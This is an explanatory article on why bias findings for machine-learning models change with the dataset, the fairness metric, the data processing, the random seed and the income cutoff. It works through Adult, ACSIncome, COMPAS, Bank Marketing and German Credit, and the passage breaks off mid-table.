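# Checking AI bias findings on several datasets

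## What a bias finding claims and how a dataset can produce it

Lenders and employers use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Researchers who study bias in these models compare how a model treats groups of people, such as women and men or younger and older applicants. They call the characteristic that defines the groups the sensitive attribute. For each group they compute a measure such as the model's accuracy or approval rate, and the difference between the two results is the gap. An architecture is the design of a model, or of a system of several models. The claim "architecture A is more biased than architecture B" normally means that A's gap was larger than B's.

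To get those two numbers, someone picked a dataset, cleaned it, trained both models on part of it and measured them on the rest. The claim omits these steps and reads as a general fact about the two designs, but the evidence comes from one dataset, and the ranking may well reverse on another.

### Four gaps from one table

Take an invented lender with 200 applicants, and suppose that it somehow learns who would have repaid, including the people it refused. (Real loan records show repayment only for approved applicants. This is a form of selection bias whenever a dataset leaves out more of one group than of the other.)

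| | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 28 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 100 men | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true or recorded outcome is positive. Here the positive outcome is repayment, and the base rate is 0.40 for women and 0.60 for men. We write $\hat Y = 1$ for an approval, $Y = 1$ for repayment, and $S$ for the group, which is $w$ for women or $m$ for men.

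The accuracy gap compares the shares of correct decisions:

$$|P(\hat Y = Y \mid S=w) - P(\hat Y = Y \mid S=m)| = |0.76 - 0.72| = 0.04$$

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) defines equality of accuracy as the case where this difference vanishes. Demographic parity ignores repayment altogether and asks for equal approval rates:

$$|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S=w) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S=m)| = |0.40 - 0.64| = 0.24$$

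Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, as long as the percentages matched. They proposed two other conditions. Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay and compares their chances of approval, the true positive rate:

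$$|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=1, S=w) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=1, S=m)| = |0.70 - 0.80| = 0.10$$

Equalized odds demands in addition that people who would default have equal chances of approval, the false positive rate:

$$|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=0, S=w) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y=0, S=m)| = |0.20 - 0.40| = 0.20$$

Equalized odds therefore yields two differences, which have to be combined to get a single number. *Common fairness metrics*, in the documentation of the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, uses the larger difference, which is 0.20 here. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, average the two with their signs kept, women minus men, which gives −0.15. Differences with opposite signs can cancel in this average. If women's true positive rate were 0.10 lower than men's and their false positive rate 0.10 higher, the average would be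 zero while Fairlearn's measure would be 0.10, so two teams could test the same model on the same dataset and disagree about whether a gap exists.

The base rate, which belongs to the data, feeds straight into some of these numbers. If $b$ is a group's base rate, its approval rate is

$$b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Leave women's two rates at 0.70 and 0.20 and raise their base rate from 0.40 to 0.60. Their approval rate goes from 0.40 to 0.50, the demographic parity gap falls from 0.24 to 0.14 and the accuracy gap halves to 0.02. The model treats repayers and defaulters exactly as before. In the other direction, a lender with perfect foresight would have no gap in accuracy or in either error rate, and its demographic parity gap on the original table would still be 0.20, the difference between the base rates.

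This problem can affect error rates too. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, even a model that estimates every individual's risk correctly will show different error rates. Suppose every applicant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, and the model approves only the 80% applicants. Among 100 men split evenly between the two types, 40 of the 50 eventual repayers get a loan. Among 100 women, 20 of whom are the 80% type, 16 of the 32 eventual repayers get one. The equal opportunity gap is 0.30, even though the rule treats any two people with the same chance of repaying identically.

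These gaps generally can't all be closed at once. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) recounts a theorem that no score can be calibrated in each group and also have equal error rates across groups, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. All of these formulas also treat the recorded $Y$ as correct, so label bias, meaning recorded outcomes that are systematically wrong for one group, enters the measurement undetected.

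### What goes into a measured gap

Chen and colleagues also split the gap in error rates, which is the same number as the accuracy gap, into three parts. With 0 and 1 for the two groups, and averaging over the training sets one might have drawn:

$$\bar\Gamma = |(\bar N_0 - \bar N_1) + (\bar B_0 - \bar B_1) + (\bar V_0 - \bar V_1)|$$

$N$ is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available columns. If a lender's columns predict men's repayment better than women's, the noise differs between the two groups, and closing the gap requires new columns or added error somewhere. $B$ is bias in the statistical sense, the error that comes from a model family too rigid for the pattern in the data. $V$ is variance, the error that comes from drawing one training set rather than another, and it tends to be larger for the group with fewer records.

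Comparing two models on the same dataset removes the noise part, at least when both gaps run in the same direction, because noise doesn't depend on the model. So a one-dataset comparison does provide information about the designs, but the two remaining parts depend on the design and the data together. A linear model has no statistical bias where the real relationship is a straight line and a lot where it curves, and a flexible model that does well with 50,000 records per group may do badly with 500. So one architecture can do better than another on one dataset and worse on a second, even if nobody made a mistake.

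The theorem takes the columns and the sample size as given, but people choose them. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) found that the choice of data-cleaning method can change how well a debiasing method works, and that much of the variability in earlier studies came from researchers not tuning their models' settings. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) found that recoding the sensitive attribute from several categories into two was enough to raise the accuracy of one debiasing method whenever it was paired with a support vector machine (an older type of classifier).

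Chance also tends to make the measured gap between groups larger than the true one. If the invented lender's model had a true positive rate of exactly 0.75 for both sexes, the rates measured on only 40 women and 60 men who would repay would still differ by about 0.07 on average, because of who happened to be in the sample. The gap in the table, 0.10, is only slightly larger. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that chance inflates several common summaries of group differences in this way, and warns that developers may give up more accuracy than they need to when removing gaps that are partly noise.

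### Where debiasing methods step in

A debiasing method is a procedure meant to shrink a gap. It can change the data before training (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing), or a trained model's outputs without changing the model (post-processing).

Reweighing is a typical pre-processing method. It gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the share the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. If the 200 applicants above were training data, women who repay would make up 0.20 of the records instead of the expected 0.25, so each would count 1.25 times, and each man who repays would count 0.83 times. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives adversarial debiasing as an example of in-processing. This method trains a second model to guess the sensitive attribute from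 the main model's predictions and penalises the main model whenever the guess is right. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets a separate approval threshold for each group, sometimes with a random element, so that the error rates match.

These methods all depend on the dataset at hand. The weights are calculated from its counts, and Hardt and colleagues need the joint distribution of score, group and outcome to set their thresholds. Thresholds that close the gap among one lender's applicants won't necessarily close it among another's.

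### When the ranking flips

Put two architectures on two datasets and suppose the gaps come out like this:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.085 |
| Architecture B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.070 |
| A minus B | −0.04 | +0.07 | +0.015 |

A is better than B by 0.04 on dataset 1 and worse by 0.07 on dataset 2. On average it is worse by 0.015, which describes neither dataset, and a third dataset could easily reverse the sign. A team with only dataset 1 would report that B is more biased, and a team with only dataset 2 would report that A is, though both measured correctly. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the difference between two models or methods changes in size or sign from one dataset to another. Here it changes by 0.11, about seven times the average difference. In a milder interaction, the difference might shrink from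 0.07 to 0.01. The ranking would stay the same, but the published effect size would not hold on other datasets.

Such flips occur in real data. In *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Pagliari, Hill and colleagues (2024) ran 2,000 trials on each of five datasets, varying the type of model, its settings and the amount of privacy-protecting noise in the training data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They correlated accuracy with group disparity, so a positive correlation means that more accurate versions tended to have wider gaps. For neural networks, the correlation was +0.449 on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, and −0.570 on LSAC, which records whether American law students passed the bar exam.

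The comparison between architectures also reverses from one dataset to another. On a loan-default dataset, neural networks were the only type with a positive correlation (+0.493), while the other four ranged from −0.283 to −0.612. On LSAC, neural networks had the most negative correlation of the five. Someone using only the loan data would conclude that neural networks sacrifice parity for accuracy and simpler models don't.

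These correlations are rougher evidence than a direct comparison of gaps, because an optimiser chose the trials and the paper defines disparity as the demographic parity gap in one place and as a difference in average loss in another. LSAC also left very little room to trade accuracy for lower disparity. The most accurate model scored 0.949 with a disparity of 0.003, and another scored 0.946 with none. The second model probably predicts a pass for nearly everyone, which is accurate because nearly everyone does pass, and which treats the groups equally. If so, the high pass rate explains a good part of the contrast.

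### Five checks with different jobs

Authors often write that a result "replicated" or is "robust" after any one of five quite different exercises.

| Check | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | The random numbers in training | Data, split and processing |
| New split | Which records train the model and which test it | Dataset and processing |
| New processing | Cleaning, coding and tuning | The raw records |
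| Retraining check | The dataset, with training repeated on it | The procedure |
| Transfer check | The dataset used for testing | The trained model |

Retraining a model with a new random seed tests for the effect of chance in training, which is large. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network on census income data 50 times, using the same data split each time. The gap in error rates between women and men varied widely between runs, while overall performance barely changed. Nearly all of the variation came from the order of the training records, and very little from the network's random starting weights.

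More recently, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested every combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, a design choice, in a speech recognition model. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. In the same runs, compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap. So even with the test data fixed, the main source of variation depended on the scenario, the combination of one dataset with one sensitive attribute. Roughly doubling the training audio and making it more diverse removed most of the seed's dominance.

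Rerunning an analysis with new seeds cannot reveal an effect of the dataset itself. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a post-processing correction to an early warning system over 20 seeds. On residency, every run changed 706 predictions, all in the international group. The runs agree because the method designates the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. If the dataset had held more international than domestic people, the correction would have gone to the domestic group just as consistently.

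Friedler and colleagues split the records of each of five datasets between training and testing in ten different ways, and found that changing the split alone caused large swings in a single debiasing method's results. In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues likewise describe the effects of such methods as often unstable across splits.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models on different subsamples of the COMPAS training data. All 100 agreed about one defendant but split almost evenly over another, so the prediction for that second defendant was effectively random. Once the team took this arbitrariness into account, predictions on most of the standard benchmarks were close to fair before anyone had applied a debiasing method. This casts doubt on studies that report having removed bias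 from these benchmarks.

New processing means handling the same records in a different way. Narla ran one post-processing method on a series of models and datasets, and it failed to help in five cases with a large initial gap. All five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data, so the failures reflected the measurement at least as much as the method.

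The retraining check repeats the whole procedure, including training, on another dataset to test whether it works again. Narla's study is also a retraining check. Across eight evaluations, in fields from criminal justice to education, the method narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 0.05. The eight evaluations use seven independent sources because the law school data appear twice, and this kind of overlap limits how much agreement between datasets can prove.

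The transfer check tests a finished model on data it wasn't trained on. A procedure can pass the retraining check on every dataset even if every model it produces fails the transfer check. Ginjala and colleagues trained their speech model on audiobook recordings six times with different random seeds. The six models' word error rates varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate speech dataset, where the model that had done best on the audiobooks did worst.

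## Income prediction on the Adult census data

Much of what researchers believe about debiasing methods comes from one table, Adult. Each of its 48,842 rows describes an American by age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours, sex, race and a few other columns. The task is to predict whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the table to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, in 1996. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reports that its makers worked at the computer company Silicon Graphics and wanted a benchmark for learning algorithms. Bias researchers adopted it later, and in 2025 it served as a test for groups of language models.

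The donated table records only whether a person's income is above $50,000, so researchers can't use it to test how a result would change at another cutoff. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to the 1994 Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau, and rebuilt a slightly larger table that contains Adult and gives every income in dollars. They found that the $50,000 cutoff was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

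### A gap before any learning

Take a rule that ignores every column and always answers "below". The counts in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) are enough to score it:

| | Below the line | Above the line | "Always below" is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14,423 | 1,769 | 89.1% |
| Men | 22,732 | 9,918 | 69.6% |
| Everyone | 37,155 | 11,687 | 76.1% |

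A rule that ignores its inputs and predicts that nobody earns more than $50,000 is 19.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. Its demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps are both zero, the best possible score, because it never makes a positive prediction. It is also wrong about all 1,769 women who earn more than $50,000.

A trained model shows much of the same pattern. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on Adult and got 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, which implies about 81% for men. The model improved on the constant rule by only three or four percentage points for women, compared with about 11 for men. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would report that the model works better for women and Black people.

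The mechanism is general. Write TNR for the true negative rate, the share of people below the line whom the model places below it. With TPR and the base rate $b$ as before, the model's accuracy for a group is

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{TNR} - b\,(\text{TNR} - \text{TPR})$$

A model with a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.94 for both sexes satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its accuracy on Adult would still be 90.3% for women and 83.7% for men. This 6.6-point gap comes from the difference in base rates alone. It would disappear only if the base rates matched or if the model's TPR equaled its TNR.

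Whether models are more accurate for men or for women also depends on the income cutoff. At a cutoff of $6,000, which nearly everyone earns more than, models recognise people above the cutoff more easily than people below it, and men, who are more often above it, get the higher accuracy. Someone could truthfully report from the same survey answers that income models are less accurate for men or that they are less accurate for women, depending on the cutoff.

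The accuracy gap between men and women can also differ between datasets with the same income cutoff. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes KDD Census-Income, a dataset related to Adult that comes from the 1994 and 1995 Current Population Surveys and also uses a $50,000 cutoff. Only 10.03% of men and 2.51% of women in it are above the cutoff. Predicting "below" for everyone is therefore right for 90.0% of men and 97.5% of women, a gap of 7.5 points, compared with 19.5 in Adult. The ratio between men and women is larger, however: men are four times as likely as women to be above the cutoff in KDD Census-Income and 2.8 times as likely in Adult. Two differences in how the datasets were built probably account for most of this. KDD Census-Income includes people of all ages and people who did not work, while everyone in Adult is at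 least 17 and works at least an hour a week. The target in KDD Census-Income is also total personal income, while Adult's is adjusted gross income (income after certain deductions).

Cleaning the data also changes the numbers, though less. Le Quy and colleagues count 3,620 rows of Adult with a missing entry, which many researchers delete. Judging by the class ratios before and after deletion, only about 13% of the people removed earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of the full table.

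### Moving the line

Because their data gave incomes in dollars, Ding and colleagues could vary the income cutoff, which Adult does not allow. They varied it from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained gradient-boosted decision trees (a sequence of small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) at each value. They then applied three debiasing methods, one of each type. The pre-processing method recodes every record into a form that hides group membership. The in-processing method adds the fairness condition to training by solving a series of reweighted problems. The post-processing method uses the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues.

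Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near an income cutoff of $25,000 than near Adult's cutoff of $50,000. Researchers who tested a method only on Adult would therefore have reported a small loss of accuracy.

Adult's base rates may explain why. A model that predicted income perfectly, but had to satisfy demographic parity while approving about as many people as there are high earners, would approve 24% of women and 24% of men. Only 10.9% of women earn more than $50,000, so it would wrongly approve 13.1% of all women. Among men, 30.4% earn more than $50,000, so it would wrongly refuse 6.4% of all men. These errors grow with the gap between the two base rates. That gap is probably widest somewhere in the middle of the income range, where a given difference in earnings moves the most people across the threshold, and $25,000 is much closer to the middle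 than $50,000 is.

The trade-off between the fairness measures also changed with the cutoff. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the remaining equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cutoff rose. In the worked case, every man the model wrongly refuses is a high earner, so men's true positive rate falls to 79% while women's stays at 100%. If the cutoff were instead so low that 90% of women and 96% of men earned more than it, and the model approved 94% of each, men's true positive rate would be 98% and the conflict between the two measures would almost disappear. Researchers have used Adult as evidence in arguing over whether demographic parity and equal opportunity conflict in practice, but much of the answer depends on the income cutoff that two engineers chose in 1996.

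At high income cutoffs, so few people remained above the cutoff that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became too wide to distinguish the methods. Estimates are already imprecise at the standard cutoff of $50,000. A team that holds out a fifth of Adult for testing has about 354 women above that cutoff, which gives a true positive rate near one half a margin of error of roughly five points either way. With a quarter as many women, the margin doubles to ten points, which is larger than most of the improvements reported in debiasing papers.

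The published results on Adult still hold at a threshold of $50,000, the 76th percentile of one year's incomes. But that threshold is arbitrary and no decision depends on it, so there is no reason to prefer the ranking of methods there over the ranking at $25,000.

### The same question in every state

Ding and colleagues then built a replacement from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau also runs. They released five prediction tasks in a software package called folktables, covering income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and whether a person still lives at last year's address. The income task, ACSIncome, uses the same question as Adult and roughly the same filters. It includes people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week in the past year and earned at least $100. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* page lists 1,664,500 rows for 2018.

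The new data cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Researchers who compare Adult with COMPAS change the people, the columns, the outcome and the institutions all at once, so they can't tell which change caused a different result. Between two states, only the people and the local economy change. This makes retraining across states an unusually clean check, and the debiasing methods' results varied by state. Ding and colleagues found that one method cut the demographic parity gap by 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Another reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others.

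Sampling error accounts for some of the scatter, particularly at the extremes, but it is unlikely to produce a swing from 0 to 10 points. In a state the size of Alabama, with about 22,000 people in the income task, testing on a fifth of them gives a standard error of roughly 1.5 points on a parity gap between two equally large groups. For a small minority in a small state, the standard error would be several times as large. The swing is an interaction in the same sense as in the example of the invented architectures A and B, and it appears here with the same columns, coding and cutoff.

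The transfer check went worse. When the team trained a model in one state and tested it in others, its accuracy and parity gap both changed in ways that its results in the original state did not predict. A model that post-processing had brought to parity in its own state could still show a clear gap in another, so buyers can't assume that a model sold as "debiased" will be at parity where they use it.

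Parity also depends on the population in which it is measured. Ding and colleagues compared applying the method once to the national population with applying it separately in each state and pooling the results. These are different goals, because a model can have parity within every state and still have a large national gap. Suppose a model approves 60% of everyone in state 1 and 20% of everyone in state 2, with perfect parity inside both. If 70% of White people and 30% of Black people live in state 1 (and the rest in state 2), the national approval rates are 48% and 32%, a gap of 16 points. Conversely, a model with no national gap can favour one group in half the states and the other group in the rest. The choice matters less for sex, because women and men live in much the same places.

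The results held up better across time than across geography. The team trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell somewhat, while violations of demographic parity stayed essentially constant, with and without a debiasing method. However, four years of steady economic growth are a mild test, and a national figure can hide states that drift in opposite directions. The result supports reusing a gap estimate a few years later in the same country, but not applying an estimate from 1994 to the present.

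### Thirty-four times the data, no smaller gap

*Retiring Adult* compared the same type of model on Adult and on 2018 data with about 34 times as many rows. The gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was 11.5 points on Adult and 14.8 points on the 2018 data, so the comparison gives no sign that a larger, more recent dataset would shrink such gaps.

Part of the explanation is that adding rows reduces the variance part of Chen and colleagues' decomposition but not the noise part. ACSIncome's ten columns, which include age, schooling, occupation, hours and marital status, are similar to Adult's. If these columns leave out more of what distinguishes high earners among Black people than among other groups, perhaps employer or seniority, then increasing the number of rows from 49,000 to 1.7 million does not supply the missing information.

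Newer data don't help either as long as incomes remain unequal between groups. As with the 80% and 20% borrowers, a model can correctly estimate each person's chance of a high income and still identify a smaller share of the true high earners in the group where they are rarer.

The two figures are also less comparable than they look, because both datasets draw the line at $50,000 but prices rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018. Adult's line corresponds to roughly $85,000 in 2018 money. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which tests on both datasets, lists 0.33 people above the line for each one below in Adult and 0.70 in its ACSIncome sample of 195,665 people, which puts 25% and 41% of people above the line. Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that moving the line changes the gaps.

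The Adult figure is also uncertain. Only 1,080 non-White people in Adult are above the income threshold, so a test set of one fifth contains at most 216 Black high earners, and the margin of error on their true positive rate is at least six or seven points. The 3.3-point rise could easily be due to chance. The comparison does fairly firmly rule out too few rows as the main cause of the gap, because in that case the gap should have almost disappeared.

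### Where the replacements stand in 2026

Recent fairness papers still use Adult. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) ranks it as the most common dataset in software fairness research, with 48 studies. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, but no folktables task. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) combines Adult's income label with education to create a three-class outcome, having found few real datasets that offered one.

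The new data have nevertheless come into common use. Fairlearn distributes ACSIncome with income in dollars, so users can choose their own threshold. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) presents FairGround, a corpus of 44 datasets that includes ten versions of folktables tasks, and *FedCF* (2025) describes these tasks as widely used. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the new data most heavily, with 120 American Community Survey tasks in its main evaluation and Adult only among 12 additional tasks.

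Some researchers have also applied the lesson about the cutoff. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) sets the ACSIncome cutoff at the median, about $38,000. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) studied how anonymising records affects gaps. They used the median by default and made the choice of cutoff a separate research question.

Researchers have followed the lesson about states less well, because they can pick one of the 51 parts and end up testing on a single dataset again. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses Alabama in 2018 because it has one of the largest fairness violations. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) ranked the states by the difference in positive outcome rates between groups and kept Utah and Alabama. Choosing unequal states is understandable, since a method for removing gaps needs a gap to remove,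 but the results may overstate how well a method works and don't show what to expect in an average state. Narla's evaluations suggest that at least one such method helps mostly where the initial gap is large and can do harm where it is small.

All 51 parts also come from one country, with one labour market and one set of racial categories, and Ding and colleagues call their data entirely US-centric. Two wider collections of fairness datasets are also mostly American. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) lists the United States for 28 entries, or 60%, in FairGround's country table. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for tables with a clearly good or bad outcome for the person. Of the 22 they found, 14 were American, three European, one Asian and none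 African.

Only one of the European datasets, the school records of 649 Portuguese pupils, was both recent and freely available. Legast and colleagues ran one in-processing method on these records, on Adult and on COMPAS, tightening its parity constraint step by step. The group measures generally improved on Adult, but on COMPAS they got worse over most of the range and recovered only at the strictest settings, where accuracy dropped sharply. Among the pupils, the gap between girls and boys was close to zero before the method was applied, and no setting improved on that. There was a clear gap by age, but older pupils in the same class have usually repeated a year, and most people would accept past failure as a reason to predict a lower grade.

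## COMPAS, Bank Marketing and German Credit: choices and errors inside a dataset

The comparison between American states kept the columns and the coding fixed and changed only the people. Most published fairness research is closer to the reverse, because many teams use the same few datasets but prepare them differently. As a result, two papers can both report results "on COMPAS" after comparing different groups of people.

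The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* shows that the field relies heavily on a few datasets. It covers 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021, which used 226 datasets in total. The most used were Adult (118 articles), COMPAS (81), German Credit (a table of bank loans, 35), Communities and Crime (26) and Bank Marketing (19). Only nine datasets appear in ten or more articles, and over 100 appear in just one.

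The popular datasets have merits. They come from real records, include a sensitive attribute, and have base rates that differ between groups. But researchers also choose them out of habit. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers who leave out a familiar dataset risk rejection for not comparing their method with earlier work. It also notes that some add experiments on a new dataset in less than a week while replying to reviewers, which favours datasets that are free to download.

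*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examines how researchers used the datasets in 142 publications. It counts each use of a dataset in a publication as one experiment, for a total of 280. In half of the 262 experiments that trained a predictive model, readers had to guess which columns the model used or could not tell at all. In 41 of the 262, the predicted outcome was unclear. Source code was available for 108 of the 280 experiments. The publications go up to 2021, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found similar practices, apart from a rapid move to the folktables data.

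### Who stays in COMPAS

COMPAS is the name of both a risk score and a dataset. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed the score to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica collected the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrests. Among people with no new arrest within two years, 44.8% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

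The COMPAS race column has six categories. Of the 69 publications on COMPAS that Simson and colleagues read, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled this column, and those 59 used eight different approaches. Thirty-eight excluded some defendants, 20 merged several categories into one, and one left the data unchanged. Fifty-three ended up with just two groups. Only the publication that left the data unchanged kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

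The most common choice was to keep only Black and white defendants. This removes 1,064 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's main file, or 15%, and leaves 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Their base rates of re-arrest are 51% and 39%, a difference of 12 points. Comparing white defendants with everyone else keeps all 7,214 people and gives base rates of about 48% and 39%, a difference of 9 points. The difference in base rates is therefore a quarter smaller with the same model and raw file, and base rates affect the demographic parity gap.

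Leaving out very small groups makes some sense, because a rate measured on a handful of people mostly reflects chance. Simson and colleagues accept that this problem has no easy solution, but they would rather see small groups reported with their uncertainty than dropped without comment, especially in a field that exists to protect minorities.

### One bank, seven versions

Bank Marketing describes phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits, and the task is to predict whether the client signed up. Nine articles in the same collection used it. They drew on two files from the official source and chose age, job or marital status as the sensitive attribute. Those that chose age split it into two groups in three different ways. In total, the nine articles used seven versions of the task.

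Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models on all seven. Twelve came from AutoGluon, a software package that builds prediction models automatically, and the last was a logistic regression. For each version, they averaged the results over ten splits of the data and ranked the models in two ways. One ranking used the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance that ignores correct negatives:

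$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The other ranking used the equalized odds gap. They then compared the rankings between versions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

The mean correlation between versions was 0.747 for F1 and 0.04 for equalized odds. A team looking for the most accurate model would have chosen roughly the same one with any version, but the results for the smallest gap in one version were almost no guide to those in another. In one case, the second-best model in one version was the second-worst in another. Simson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the debiasing methods that Friedler and colleagues had compared, and those rankings were also unstable.

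Some of this instability is unsurprising. A model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and single clients alike, so the ranking can change with the sensitive attribute. Chance probably contributes too. The best and worst models in a version differed by only 0.10 on average in equalized odds, compared with 0.20 in F1, and small differences are easily reordered. With 13 models, the correlation between two unrelated rankings is typically as far as 0.3 from zero, so a single pair of versions proves little, though the mean over all 21 pairs is more reliable. Separating chance from a real interaction would require checking how well the equalized odds ranking agrees with itself across different splits of the same version. In either case, a fairness ranking from one version of the data is not a reliable basis for choosing a model.

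### Running every choice

Psychologists ran into this problem earlier. When several teams analysed the same data, they reached very different results because each had made many small choices that nobody could show to be right or wrong. One response is multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the choices and the reasonable options for each, runs the whole analysis once for every combination (a "universe"), and reports the full spread of results instead of one number.

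Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied this to the folktables task of predicting who has public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute. They varied nine decisions, including which columns to leave out, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to group ages and incomes, which of four types of model to train, how to split the records, and where to set the cutoff on the model's score. Combining the options gives 61,440 universes.

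The equalized odds gap ran from 0 to 1, its full possible range. It was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.192), so many models with similar performance had very different gaps. Simson and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation each decision explained. The way of splitting the records into training and test data accounted for 37.5%, the score cutoff for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for another 31.3%. The type of model on its own was not among the ten largest effects, so it explained at most about half a percent. A paper that compared these four types of model with the other choices fixed would mostly have reported the effects of those other choices.

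Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and changed only the evaluation. The 28 evaluations differed in how they grouped races, whether they excluded small groups and which part of the population they tested on. For 94.51% of the models, the gap differed by at least 0.9 between the most and least favorable evaluations. One fairly typical model had a gap of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another. They call picking the evaluation that makes a model look good "fairness hacking".

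Those figures overstate how far sensible analysts would disagree. When the evaluation keeps all the racial categories separate, the reported gap is the largest difference between any two of them, and the smallest group makes up 0.01% of the training data. If the test data contain two people from such a group, their true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a single mistake can send the gap close to its maximum. This may also be why the split mattered so much, since it determines how many members of the tiny groups end up in the test data. Simson and colleagues also included several options because they are common rather than good practice, such as excluding subgroups, which they strongly discourage. Including enough bad options in a multiverse can make a result look fragile.

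Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the universes, about 600 runs, gave nearly the same estimates as the full set of which decisions mattered most, so running all of them is unnecessary. To check a claim comparing architectures A and B, a researcher can compute A's gap minus B's gap in each universe and see how often the sign changes.

### The missing women in German Credit

A multiverse analysis varies what people do with the raw records, but every version uses the same records and documentation, so it can't reveal mistakes in them. German Credit contains such a mistake, and it has affected published results for decades.

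German Credit holds 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. Borrowers repaid 700 of them as agreed. Bad loans were deliberately oversampled, so their 30% share is far higher than the bank's actual rate. The data also leaves out applicants whom the bank refused.

One column combines marital status and sex. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German description of the data, lists five kinds of borrower but only four codes, because single men and women who are not single share code 2. It also gives the percentage of good and bad loans for each kind, from which one can recover the number of people. The version that most researchers download is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), and its documentation gives each of the five descriptions a code of its own. The labels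 therefore slip by one place from code 3 onwards:

| Code | Borrowers it really covers | Number | Bad loans | Label in the 1994 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
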